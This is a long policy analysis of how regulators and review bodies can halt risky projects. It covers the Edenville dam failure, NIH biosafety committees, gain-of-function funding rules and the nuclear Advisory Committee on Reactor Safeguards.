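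In some ways the change weakened oversight. Michigan required high-hazard dams to pass a flood only about half as large as the federal standard did, so Edenville, which had broken the federal standard for two decades, now appeared to meet the legal one. The state also started with very little information. It asked FERC for the inspection records on 13 September, but federal restrictions on energy infrastructure information slowed the request, and the state took about four months to get what it needed from FERC and Boyce. Meanwhile, Mueller planned to lay off about half the company's staff because the dam no longer earned money from electricity.

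France and colleagues concluded that revocation had not reduced the risk from the dam. They thought all of FERC's enforcement options would have made matters worse by cutting the income that might have paid for the repair.

Ending a drug trial removes the danger because patients stop taking the drug. FERC's order ended power generation at Edenville, but the hazard was the lake, which remained.

### What Michigan knew and could have ordered

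Two state engineers visited Edenville on 4 October 2018 and judged the dam to be in fair condition, with nothing likely to cause immediate failure. In January 2019 Boyce's consultant calculated that the spillways could pass 54% of the maximum flood, just enough to meet Michigan's requirement. The state asked about the figures in March and told Boyce in April that it wouldn't object to normal operation while it waited for an answer.

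The calculation assumed that the gates could open fully, but they couldn't. In September 2019, engineers working for the Four Lakes Task Force, a local body arranging to buy the dams for the two surrounding counties, told the state that Edenville could not meet its standard without repairs. By early February 2020, the state had done its own calculation and agreed. The state had taken 16 months to find that the dam failed Michigan's standard as well as FERC's.

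Knowing this, the state gave Boyce a permit on 9 April 2020 to refill the lake to its normal summer level after a winter at a lower one. New gate hoists were due that autumn, and the extra spillways would take several years. William Sturtevant, a dam engineer who testified for the property owners, accepted that such a timetable was normal but said the regulator should have kept the lake as low as possible in the meantime. Like the Toddbrook engineer, the state did not require the water to be kept low until the work was done.

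The state could have used two powers. Where it expected significant damage, it could limit a dam's operation, for instance by making the owner let the river flow through without storing water. In more serious cases, it could order the owner to repair the dam, lower the lake or remove the dam. The owner could ask for a hearing before either order became final. Michigan law required dams to have enough spillway capacity, but it didn't automatically require owners to keep the lake low until they had provided that capacity.

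The judge, James Redford, thought the state would have struggled to justify limiting operations, because no engineer's report had called the normal lake level unsafe. He also found that the state had no authority to issue an emergency order without an imminent danger of failure. This reading seems narrow, because the statute, as quoted earlier in his opinion, applies to a dam in imminent danger "or" one that is threatening to cause harm. His finding shortens the passage and merges the two conditions. France and colleagues took a broader view, writing that the state could have ordered Boyce to breach the dam, or breached it itself if necessary, but had not yet developed a case for doing so.

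Michigan's firmest action was against lowering the lake. In autumn 2019 Boyce and the task force asked to lower it by eight feet for the winter because ice was making the gates hard to operate safely. The state refused, concluding that they hadn't ruled out good alternatives such as regular de-icing. Boyce lowered the lake anyway. On 1 May 2020 the state sued Boyce over the mussels that had died in this drawdown and one in 2018. Its biologists had estimated the damage from the 2018 drawdown at more than $300 million.

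The property owners argued that the state had put mussels before people. Judge Redford rejected this on 23 April 2026, finding credible the officials' testimony that safety came first. He noted that Boyce and the task force had wanted the lake kept low only for the winter and had always meant to refill it.

The state won completely, but the owners' claim was hard to prove. They had to show that the state had in effect taken their property by abusing its power in actions aimed at that property. Under Michigan law, neither inaction nor careless licensing is enough. The judge found that the state had acted promptly and followed normal practice, but he did not have to decide whether a more cautious regulator would have kept the lake low.

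### How the dam failed

Heavy rain fell on 18 May 2020. A storm that size comes every 25 to 50 years, but the ground was saturated and partly frozen, so it caused a flood of a size that comes every 100 to 200 years. The operators opened the gates only about seven feet, because forcing them higher could have injured staff or damaged the gates. By the next afternoon the lake was 5.5 feet above normal and three feet above its previous record, set in 1929.

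At 5:35 p.m. a section of embankment 40 to 80 feet wide gave way in less than ten seconds, although the water had not gone over the top. France and colleagues identified the cause as static liquefaction, the same sudden loss of strength that destroyed the Brumadinho dam. At Edenville it happened in wet sand that the builders had barely compacted. The flood then overwhelmed the next dam downstream, at Sanford. Nobody died, largely because a county emergency manager who distrusted the reports from the dam had ordered an evacuation the night before.

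France and colleagues found that enough public money, provided many years earlier, would have paid for a larger spillway, which would have kept the lake lower and almost certainly prevented the failure. But the embankment would still have been weak and could have failed in a bigger flood.

FERC had come close to finding the weakness at Edenville. In 1993 and 1994, when an earlier owner was seeking a licence, FERC questioned whether a few soil samples could represent such a long embankment, and asked for the drilling records and more drilling. The owner's consultant replied that the builders had used the same material throughout, and the investigators found no sign that FERC pursued the matter. Nobody calculated the stability of the section that failed, which had an unusually steep slope.

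In 2005 a review listed 15 ways the Edenville dam might fail. One was that a record lake level would weaken the embankment and cause a slope to collapse, which is very close to what happened. The review classed this danger as ruled out, and inspections in 2010 and 2015 kept that classification, much as Toddbrook's inspectors had accepted their predecessors' conclusions.

A calculation for the steep section of the embankment would probably have led engineers to recommend flattening or supporting it. Boyce could have afforded that work, and the dam's owners had already strengthened other sections. FERC spent 14 years demanding a bigger spillway, a $5 million to $10 million repair that the owner said it couldn't pay for. FERC never asked for the cheaper embankment repair, which would probably have saved the dam. The spillway demand was sound, but by concentrating on it the engineers and regulators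 missed the weakness in the embankment.

### Would a lower lake have saved Edenville?

Ordering the lake lowered would have been much quicker than building a new spillway, but it might not have worked. Wixom Lake was small compared with the flood, which would have refilled much of the space created by lowering it. The table gives the estimates in Judge Redford's opinion, in feet above sea level.

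| Lake level | Feet |
|---|---|
| Normal summer level | 675.8 |
| Previous record, 1929 | 678.3 |
| Level at failure, 2020 | 681.3 |
| Peak with all gates fully open (France and colleagues) | 680.2 |
| Peak with gates fully open and the lake lowered beforehand (France and colleagues) | 679.9 |
| Peak with the lake lowered beforehand (property owners' hydrologist) | 679.9 |
| Level at which the dam would still have stood (property owners' soil engineer) | 680.3 |

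The two sides' estimates of the peak lake level are very close, but they disagreed about whether sand that failed with the lake at 681.3 feet would have held at about 680. The property owners' soil engineer, Allen Marr, modelled the embankment and concluded that it would have held. France and colleagues thought the outcome uncertain, because the lake would have stayed high for several hours and nobody knows exactly what triggers static liquefaction.

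Judge Redford preferred their analysis, partly because they had used measurements from both rivers that feed the lake. He concluded that a lower lake would probably have delayed the failure without preventing it. Scott Olson, an expert for the state, conceded that Marr could be right but objected to the precision, since such calculations can be wrong by 30% or more even for better-documented failures.

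### What the licence was worth to the owner

Threatening to revoke a licence works only if the owner would rather pay for repairs than lose it. According to France and colleagues, Edenville's electricity didn't earn enough to pay for the spillway. On those figures, losing the licence was cheaper than building it. Boyce had considered surrendering the licence in 2013, which should have suggested to FERC that the threat was weak.

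France and colleagues argue that regulators need a stronger threat: the power to order an owner to remove a dangerous dam, and to remove it themselves if the owner refuses. FERC could order removal only in an emergency. Local residents would have fought a removal order fiercely, because the lake supported property values, tourism and tax revenue, and they paid nothing towards the dam's safety. France and colleagues suggest that fear of losing the lake might have persuaded the counties to buy the dam, or help pay for the spillway, years earlier.

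The best argument in FERC's favour is that, after the revocation, the counties and the task force began arranging to buy and repair the dams. In May 2019 a state court set the legal lake level at the counties' request, which let them tax lakeside owners to pay for repairs. In December the task force signed an agreement to buy all four dams. Local people had begun organising before FERC acted, so the revocation was probably not the only reason, but it made the matter urgent. The task force's first payment was due in January 2020 but was delayed until June, and the Edenville dam failed before then.

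## Laboratory biosafety committees and the national panels above them

Few American universities could bear the loss of NIH money as easily as Edenville's owner bore the loss of its licence, and they risk that loss if they break the agency's rules on genetic engineering. The rules, known as the NIH Guidelines, date from 1976, and the current edition is NIH (2024). Any institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must have an institutional biosafety committee to review it.

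### What a biosafety committee must approve

A biosafety committee has at least five members, two of whom have no other connection with the institution and represent the people living nearby. At UNT Health, a university in Texas, the vice president for research appoints the members to three-year terms. Research vice presidents usually have to bring in grants, so the person who picks the reviewers has an interest in what they approve.

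The committee decides which of four biosafety levels an experiment needs, from an ordinary teaching bench to a sealed laboratory where staff wear suits with their own air supply. It also checks whether the rooms, procedures and staff are good enough. It mainly judges whether the laboratory can do the work safely, whereas an ethics board has to weigh a study's risks against the value of the knowledge. A biosafety committee may therefore approve a very dangerous experiment with a poor rationale if the laboratory is well run. The national panels described below exist partly to judge whether such experiments are worth the risk.

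Under the rules summarised by Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2026), researchers need approval from both NIH and the biosafety committee before working with genes for the most potent toxins. The committee alone approves experiments that transfer genes into people and most work on genetically modified microbes that cause disease.

Some lower-risk experiments can begin as soon as the researcher registers them with the committee. Members read the registration afterwards and can still demand changes, but the work proceeds by default. The researcher also makes the first guess about which category applies. The sensible rule in the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) is to register anything that seems unclear.

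In August NIH (2026) compared these rules with a draft policy that would replace them.

| Type of work | Current rules | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Some low-risk work on modified microbes | Notice to the committee | Approval first, which one member may give |
| Natural microbes that cause human disease | Not covered | Approval first, which one member may give for the milder ones |
| Gene transfer into people | Committee approval for every trial | Committee approval for riskier products, such as those that can replicate |
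| Modified plants | Approval or notice, depending on the work | Not covered |
| Lowering an experiment's containment | NIH approval | NIH approval the first time for the two most dangerous groups of microbes; otherwise the committee's |

The second row would close a gap in the current Guidelines, which focus on engineered genetic material and so can leave out a laboratory growing an unmodified but dangerous bacterium. Under the draft, published in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), researchers could not start any covered work just by giving notice. Comments closed on 19 October. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks rule changes for its researchers, still listed the draft as under consideration.

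### A penalty measured in grants

A researcher who skips the committee breaks a condition of the institution's funding rather than a law. According to training slides from Nova Southeastern University, NIH can then suspend, limit or end its funding for this kind of research at the institution, or require the institution to get NIH's approval in advance for some or all of the work.

According to an NIH brochure posted by San Diego State University, everyone at a covered institution must comply with the NIH Guidelines, even if their own project has other funding. A company that takes no NIH money can lawfully ignore the Guidelines unless local law requires compliance. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has applied them to every laboratory in the city since 1977.

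Cutting off a university's funding would punish many laboratories for one laboratory's mistake, so NIH would probably do it only after something outrageous. Requiring advance approval is easier and may be a more believable threat.

### What the committees have stopped

NIH collects committees' membership lists and accident reports but not their votes, so there seems to be no national count of refusals. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post the minutes of every committee meeting since 1 June 2025 on a public website. Someone could now count refusals from those minutes, though, as with the ethics boards, they would need to include proposals that a committee sent back with questions.

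Older evidence suggests that some committees barely functioned. In 2004 Edward Hammond's Sunshine Project, a small group campaigning against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. It reported in *Mandate for Failure* that many could not produce useful ones and that some were not meeting. The group had strong views about biodefence research, but bias does not easily explain missing minutes.

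The University of Wisconsin–Madison found that one of its laboratories had done experiments with drug-resistant *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a lasting fever, without the required approval. In 2010 it barred the professor in charge from laboratory work for five years, and it paid a $40,000 federal fine. The university halted the work, and the reason is on record, but its biosafety committee had no chance to refuse the experiments because it never received a proposal for them.

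A worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella* in February 2006, but the university did not tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until more than a year later, after Hammond's group had asked for its records. The CDC helps run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of dangerous microbes and toxins under a statute that applies whoever funds the research. In mid-2007 the CDC used its power to suspend all of the university's work with listed agents, including in laboratories that had done nothing wrong, much as OHRP did at Johns Hopkins. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

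In both cases someone with power over the laboratory acted once they knew, but they found out late. The draft policy is aimed at this delay. It would require institutions to tell NIH within about 24 hours of discovering work without committee approval, and to post the incident report online. Because the rule would apply only to work an institution discovers, a university could still protect itself by not looking very hard.

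### Chemical safety and the Texas Tech explosion

Chemists face much weaker review than biologists. The federal laboratory standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces, requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan and appoint a chemical hygiene officer. It calls for a committee only "if appropriate". The plan must say which operations need prior approval, but the employer chooses them and may choose very few. Most experiments begin without any outsider's knowledge.

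On 7 January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and suffered burns and an eye injury when an explosive compound detonated. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported on the case in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011). The supervising researchers had set a verbal limit on how much of the compound anyone should make, but two students made about a hundred times that amount. The funder, the Department of Homeland Security, had attached no safety conditions specific to the work.

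The university's safety office inspected laboratories, but its staff could do little beyond recording problems and asking researchers to correct them. Some researchers saw the inspections as an intrusion on their academic freedom. The safety staff also did not report to the officials who oversaw research, so researchers who ignored the staff had little to fear.

An inspector with the power to stop work might not have prevented this explosion, because no one had to submit the experiment beforehand and an occasional visit would have had to fall on the right day to catch two students making too much of an explosive. A rule requiring approval for work with explosives would have had a better chance, because a reviewer would at least have asked how the students knew the limit. Reports of earlier near misses would have helped too, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the university did not reliably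 document earlier incidents or tell people about them.

The Chemical Safety Board recommended that safety inspectors report directly to someone with the authority to make improvements, but it did not ask for inspectors who could shut laboratories. Balmforth later proposed a similar arrangement for the supervising engineers of English reservoirs. The board itself can only make recommendations. It had collected information on 120 other accidents in university laboratories since 2001, so the weakness was not limited to Texas.

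### The gene therapy panel that lost its vote

NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, when biologists were worried about the first genetic engineering experiments. By 1990 it was also reviewing trials that put new genes into patients. Although nominally advisory, it had something close to a veto, because a trial covered by NIH's guidelines could not begin until the committee had discussed it in public and the NIH director had approved it. The FDA reviewed the same trials separately and in private.

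Companies and many researchers complained that NIH review duplicated the FDA's, and by the mid-1990s most proposals resembled earlier ones. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve individual trials and left that to the FDA. The NIH committee continued to discuss unusual proposals in public, but its advice was no longer binding.

The committee had already reviewed the University of Pennsylvania trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died. Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disease, which he controlled with diet and drugs. Researchers wanted to test whether a modified cold virus could carry a working gene into the liver. Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported in *The Biotech Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (New York Times, 1999) that when the committee considered the trial in December 1995, some members thought it too risky for volunteers who were not seriously ill. The committee approved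 the trial after the researchers offered to put the virus into the bloodstream instead of directly into the liver.

The FDA later had the researchers go back to the liver route because it worried that virus in the general circulation might reach the reproductive organs. Nobody told the committee, which was being reorganised at the time. Gelsinger received the virus on 13 September 1999 and died four days later of a violent immune reaction.

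In effect, this overrode the committee, though probably not deliberately. The FDA had binding power, and it argued reasonably from a different concern. It is also unclear whether the committee's condition would have saved Gelsinger, since much of a virus injected into a vein ends up in the liver anyway. The members had first objected that people with a mild disease should not take this risk at all. That objection would have kept him out of the trial, but they dropped it in exchange for the change of route.

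The committee may also have received less information because it had lost its vote. After the death, NIH asked for reports from other trials that used the same type of virus. Deborah Nelson and Rick Weiss wrote in the Washington Post in January 2000 that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious medical events to NIH. The patients' diseases probably caused many of those events, and the FDA had its own reports. But a panel that discusses risk in public needs to know when patients get ill. The Guidelines required researchers to send NIH these reports, and there was little sign that anyone feared the consequences of not sending them.

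The FDA suspended the Pennsylvania institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000. Later that year NIH restored a limited power to delay to its committee: a trial could not enrol anyone until the committee had decided whether it needed a public discussion and, if so, had held one. Researchers did not have to follow the committee's advice. In 2018 NIH proposed ending this review on the grounds that other bodies now did the job, and it did so in 2019. A gene therapy trial still needs approval from a biosafety committee, an ethics board and the FDA, but no national panel has to discuss it in public first.

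### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which NIH manages, advises the government on biological research that someone could misuse. Its hardest case came in 2011, after Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier had submitted his results to Science and Kawaoka to Nature.

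The board saw the papers only after NIH had funded the experiments and the researchers had finished them, and it could only advise on publication. In December 2011 its members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this advice to the researchers and the journals, who had no legal duty to follow it. The journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the details only to scientists who needed them, but the officials never found a workable one.

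In March 2012 the board met again to review revised versions. It voted 18 to 0 in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Members had new information, including clarifications about how dangerous the Rotterdam virus was, and some had been persuaded that health agencies could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to NIH afterwards that the meeting had been arranged to produce that result. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

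The board's advice therefore halted publication, but only for several months. A different official had the only binding power over the Dutch paper. The Netherlands treated the manuscript as a controlled export, so Fouchier needed a licence before he could send the revised version to Science. He objected but then applied, and the government granted the licence.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. No one could have punished a laboratory for breaking it. It held partly because the field was small and everyone knew who was doing what, and probably also because the researchers feared that governments would impose something worse.

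### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014 CDC staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. These incidents made it harder to argue that the best laboratories don't make mistakes, though neither involved gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. That October the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily.

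The federal pause stopped 21 projects, according to Donald McNeil's New York Times report *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (2017). NIH later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The government suspended the projects so that the biosecurity board and others could work out a policy, which took three years. No review body had judged the projects too dangerous.

When the pause ended in December 2017, The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) described an extra layer of review for grant proposals. Staff at the funding agency would refer proposals likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen to a group of officials from across the health department. The group would advise the agency, which would make the final decision.

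Only three projects had reached this group by early 2023, and it seems to have refused none of them. The small number could mean that researchers had stopped proposing such work, that the definition was narrow, or that staff were not referring proposals they should have. *Public Health Preparedness* (GAO, 2023) identified a weakness in the referral process. Staff had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create such a pathogen, but the department had never explained what that meant.

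A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, shows how much depended on that first judgement. NIH staff decided in 2016 that the pause did not apply, but required the researchers to stop and tell NIH immediately if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that this had happened and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018 and that nobody at NIH had objected. The viruses were too distantly related to the cause of Covid-19 to have started the pandemic. The condition resembled a drug trial's stopping boundary, but nobody independent was monitoring the data.

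### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In May 2024, the Biden administration published a broader review policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it. The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China, suspend it elsewhere, and write a new policy within 120 days.

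Two days later NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would take no new applications for such work. In June NIH went further, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. It would end funding for projects by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other projects that met the definition.

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took more than 14 months to produce. It came out on 20 July and replaced the 2024 policy and its predecessors. It bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research only after a new independent review body has confirmed that it doesn't belong in the banned class.

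The definition covers research that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it to evade treatment, and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The earlier policies worked largely from lists of pathogens, while this one can apply to any harmful agent. That makes it harder for a researcher to avoid review by choosing an unlisted pathogen, but also harder to know in advance whether a project is legal to fund.

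### Who can stop an experiment now

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The researcher | Must halt at once if the work may be dangerous gain-of-function research, and tell the funder within 24 hours |
| The university's designated contact | Must certify every application for federal funding, so can block one by not signing |
| The university's biosafety committee | Can refuse approval for work under the NIH Guidelines |
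| The university's new review entity | Assesses the risk with the researcher and checks the safety plan at least once a year |
| The independent review body | Recommends |
| The funding agency | Decides, and can suspend or end funding and bar the recipient for up to five years |
| The Federal Select Agent Program | Can suspend a laboratory's work with listed microbes and toxins |

The independent body is therefore advisory, like the group it replaces, but it has some advantages. A proposal must wait for its review, which should take no more than 90 days where practicable, and the policy has no provision for the project to proceed if the review is late. The body must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, with sensitive details removed. Anyone who compared the report with the list of grants could see whether an agency regularly ignored the advice and ask it to explain.

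The review body still depends on others to send it the right projects. The researcher first decides whether a proposal meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. The university and the funding agency check that answer, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, so it could miss a wrong answer that got past the others.

Lying is riskier than it used to be because each grant must now state that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay, the wording that matters under the False Claims Act. A university that knowingly gave a false answer might be sued for up to three times what the government lost, in addition to losing funding.

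Privately funded research remains the largest gap in oversight. Universities that take federal money for biology must report potentially dangerous work funded from other sources, but a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. Officials concede in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new law. Purely computational research, including the design of new agents on a computer, is also mostly exempt.

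### Recorded stops up to late 2026

| Measure | Projects stopped or reviewed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | 21 stopped | 10 exempted before the pause ended |
| Case-by-case review, December 2017 to early 2023 | 3 reviewed | Apparently none refused |
| Suspension since 2025 | 40 stopped | Still paused |

The rows can't show a trend because each measure used a different definition. The last figure comes from 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the American policy. About half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies that did not directly involve a pathogen. If that is right, the suspension has covered much work that few people would call a pandemic risk. But drug-resistant tuberculosis is a serious danger, and making a strain harder to treat would fit the policy's definition.

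Scientists disagree about the policy, including those who want strict rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, told the same feature's reporters that it could be either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought its purpose was to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would make the country worse at responding to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. Supporters can answer that the 2017 system reviewed only three projects in five years, and that a single escape could kill more people than all the delayed studies would save, though neither side can reliably estimate the risk of an escape.

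NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project stopped, with no further decision needed, until the agencies have issued their guidance and the independent body exists. Only the researchers lose anything if the agencies are late. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the body and 17 November for the guidance. In mid-November, Harvard was still telling its researchers to watch for the guidance.

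## Reactor advisers and shuttle engineers: recorded objections that can be overruled

US nuclear regulators and NASA go further than the new biology policy, with its yearly report on a panel's advice. Both agencies give specialists a right to be heard and put their objections on the record, and officials who go ahead anyway must do so knowing of the objection. The nuclear regulators adopted this arrangement after a dispute over a reactor near Detroit, and NASA adopted it after losing the space shuttle Columbia.

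### The letter about Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The application went to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The plant, later known as Fermi 1, was to be a fast breeder reactor, cooled by liquid sodium and meant to produce more fuel than it used. Nobody had run one on that scale. EBR-I, a small experimental breeder in Idaho, had partly melted two months earlier.

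The AEC asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside scientists and engineers, for an opinion. On 6 June 1956 the committee replied that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the necessary experiments would be finished in time unless the AEC expanded its research.

The fuel in a fast reactor sits close together, so a small change in its shape can raise the power. If the rods bend inwards as they heat up, the reaction speeds up and heats them further. Melted fuel might also slump into a denser mass and release a burst of energy. The committee could not rule out either event, though it did not predict that they would happen.

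The AEC granted a construction permit on 4 August 1956, with one commissioner, Thomas Murray, dissenting. The company would still have to show that the reactor was safe before it could get a licence to operate it. Research could continue during construction, and the company would bear the loss if the results were bad. This was a serious argument for granting the permit, though it is harder to refuse a licence to a company that has already spent tens of millions of dollars.

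The AEC's handling of the letter was much harder to defend. Murray had told a congressional hearing about the committee's doubts. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, asked for the letter. The AEC would share it only in confidence, and he refused. The AEC then issued the permit without publishing the letter.

### What Congress changed in 1957

Anderson responded by changing the law. The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, best known for limiting companies' liability for nuclear accidents, also made the ACRS a statutory committee. The Act required the committee to review every application for a power or test reactor, and required the AEC to make the committee's reports public.

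The law changed the answers to two of the five questions about a review body's power. The AEC now had to wait for the committee's report before deciding on an application, and the public would know if it went against the report. The AEC still appointed the committee's members and could license a reactor they opposed.

The committee began reporting under the new law within weeks. An early report, the ACRS's *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), concerned a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio. Some of the committee's letters were blunt. In July 1958, the ACRS's *Elk River Nuclear Power Plant* (1958) called the information on a plant in Minnesota "too meager to serve as a basis for a judgment".

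The following month the committee heard an oral presentation about a reactor for the city of Piqua, Ohio. The ACRS's *Proposed Nuclear Power Reactor for the City of Piqua, Ohio* (1958) gave its tentative view that the site was not suitable. By May 1959 the committee had received a revised proposal, and it accepted the site on three conditions: adequate containment, a low leakage rate and a sound design for a fairly new type of reactor. The reactor started up in 1963. The letters don't show whether the objection delayed the project, so Piqua doesn't count as a halt, but the committee did get conditions attached to a site it had at first opposed.

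### Fermi 1 in court and in operation

Trade unions, including the auto workers, challenged the Fermi 1 permit. A federal appeals court set it aside in 1960, but the Supreme Court restored it in June 1961 by seven votes to two. The majority held that the AEC could wait to make its final safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas called this a "light-hearted approach" to a deadly technology. He thought momentum would favor a company once it had invested millions.

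In October 1962 the committee changed its view and accepted operation at up to 1 megawatt, a tiny fraction of the planned 200. The ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) says that new data from "vigorous programs" of research by the company, the AEC and groups abroad had removed the committee's earlier reservations. Fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union had been running for some time, and EBR-I had operated with two more sets of fuel. Engineers now understood much better how the fuel would bend and how the reaction would respond to heat.

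On 5 October 1966, while the reactor was running at about 31 megawatts, a loose piece of metal lining blocked the flow of sodium to part of the fuel, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Designers had added the lining late in the project to protect the reactor vessel if fuel ever melted. The operators shut the reactor down, the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel, and nobody was hurt. The ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) records the committee's review, in December 1969, of the company's preparations for a restart. The reactor ran again from 1970 until 1972.

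The accident is weak proof that the committee was right in 1956, although critics of nuclear power often cite it as such. The members had withdrawn their reservations four years before the accident and had never warned of loose metal. The 1956 letter may have done more good by asking for research, although the AEC had its own reasons to study fast reactors. As at Edenville, where engineers argued for years about floods, the failure came from a part that few people had worried about.

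### How publication affected the advice

A public letter can delay a project even if its advice is not binding, so the regulator has a reason to bargain over it in advance. In 1966 committee members drafted a letter about their concern that the containment buildings of the large new reactors might not hold if the fuel melted. The AEC's leaders feared how a public letter would affect licensing, and the committee agreed to hold it back while an AEC task force studied the problem.

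The task force reported in 1967 and mostly emphasized preventing a meltdown with better emergency cooling. The members had probably gained something, since emergency cooling became a central issue in reactor safety. But the public didn't get the warning when it might have mattered to towns deciding whether to welcome a plant. Mandatory publication covers only the letters a committee sends, so members can still negotiate over letters they haven't sent.

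After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reformers tried to strengthen the committee by reducing its mandatory work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory role in 1975, planned to ask Congress to end the mandatory reviews, according to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. Congress left them in place. In April 1981 the NRC changed its rules to let the committee take part in writing safety regulations.

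### The committee since the 2025 order

The committee still advises the NRC's five commissioners, who appoint its members, and reports directly to them rather than through the NRC's staff. Most of its meetings are open to the public, according to the NRC's web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, also requires the committee's licensing reviews to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

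The committee has reorganised itself accordingly. It now has three subcommittees instead of nine or ten, according to the NRC transcript *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026). A single expert screens each document and recommends whether the committee should review it. The chairman, Gregory Halnon, told the commissioners in June 2026, "We are not a gate that you have to go through." That is true in that the committee can't refuse a licence, but the law still requires its report on a new reactor.

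Some of these changes may improve the committee's advice. The committee used to wait for the NRC's staff to finish, so companies saw its review as one more delay at the end. The committee now works alongside the staff and can raise a problem while there is still time to fix it.

Vice-chairman Dave Petti also described a less reassuring case at the meeting, in which a company with a brand-new technology wanted to depart from accepted design standards. The committee objected, and the NRC's staff disagreed with it. Petti said the staff still had plenty of time to say no, but he thought it better to settle the question at the start. The AEC had also relied on being able to refuse later when it let construction begin at Fermi 1.

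The same company had marked all of its design criteria as trade secrets. Petti said that a letter about an application in which everything was secret was among the hardest the committee had ever produced, because members could not discuss the details in an open meeting. A committee can publish its conclusion in such a case, but outsiders have little way to judge whether an override is reasonable. Petti also worried that the staff would feel pressure to accept incomplete applications, since accepting one starts an 18-month clock.

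In November 2026 the NRC went further and rewrote its regulations. Both the NRC's chairman and Halnon supported the change in the announcement, which Newsroom America carried as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026), an investment newsletter.

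| The committee's work | Before the new rule | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to build and operate new reactors | Review required by law | Still required, but limited to safety-significant matters |
| Licence renewals | Automatic review | Review only if the commissioners ask |
| General safety studies | Committee could start its own | Needs the commissioners' approval |
| NRC's safety research programme | Review every three years | Cut back |

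The second row affects 85 expected renewals. Until now the committee has had to consider each one, and any report went on the application's record, under the eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Gayed reports that the NRC estimates 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 of travel per renewal, or about 7,400 hours for all 85. Those savings look small next to the 73,100 hours that cutting the research reviews would save. The stronger argument for the change is that most renewals involve familiar reactors and the committee's members work part-time.

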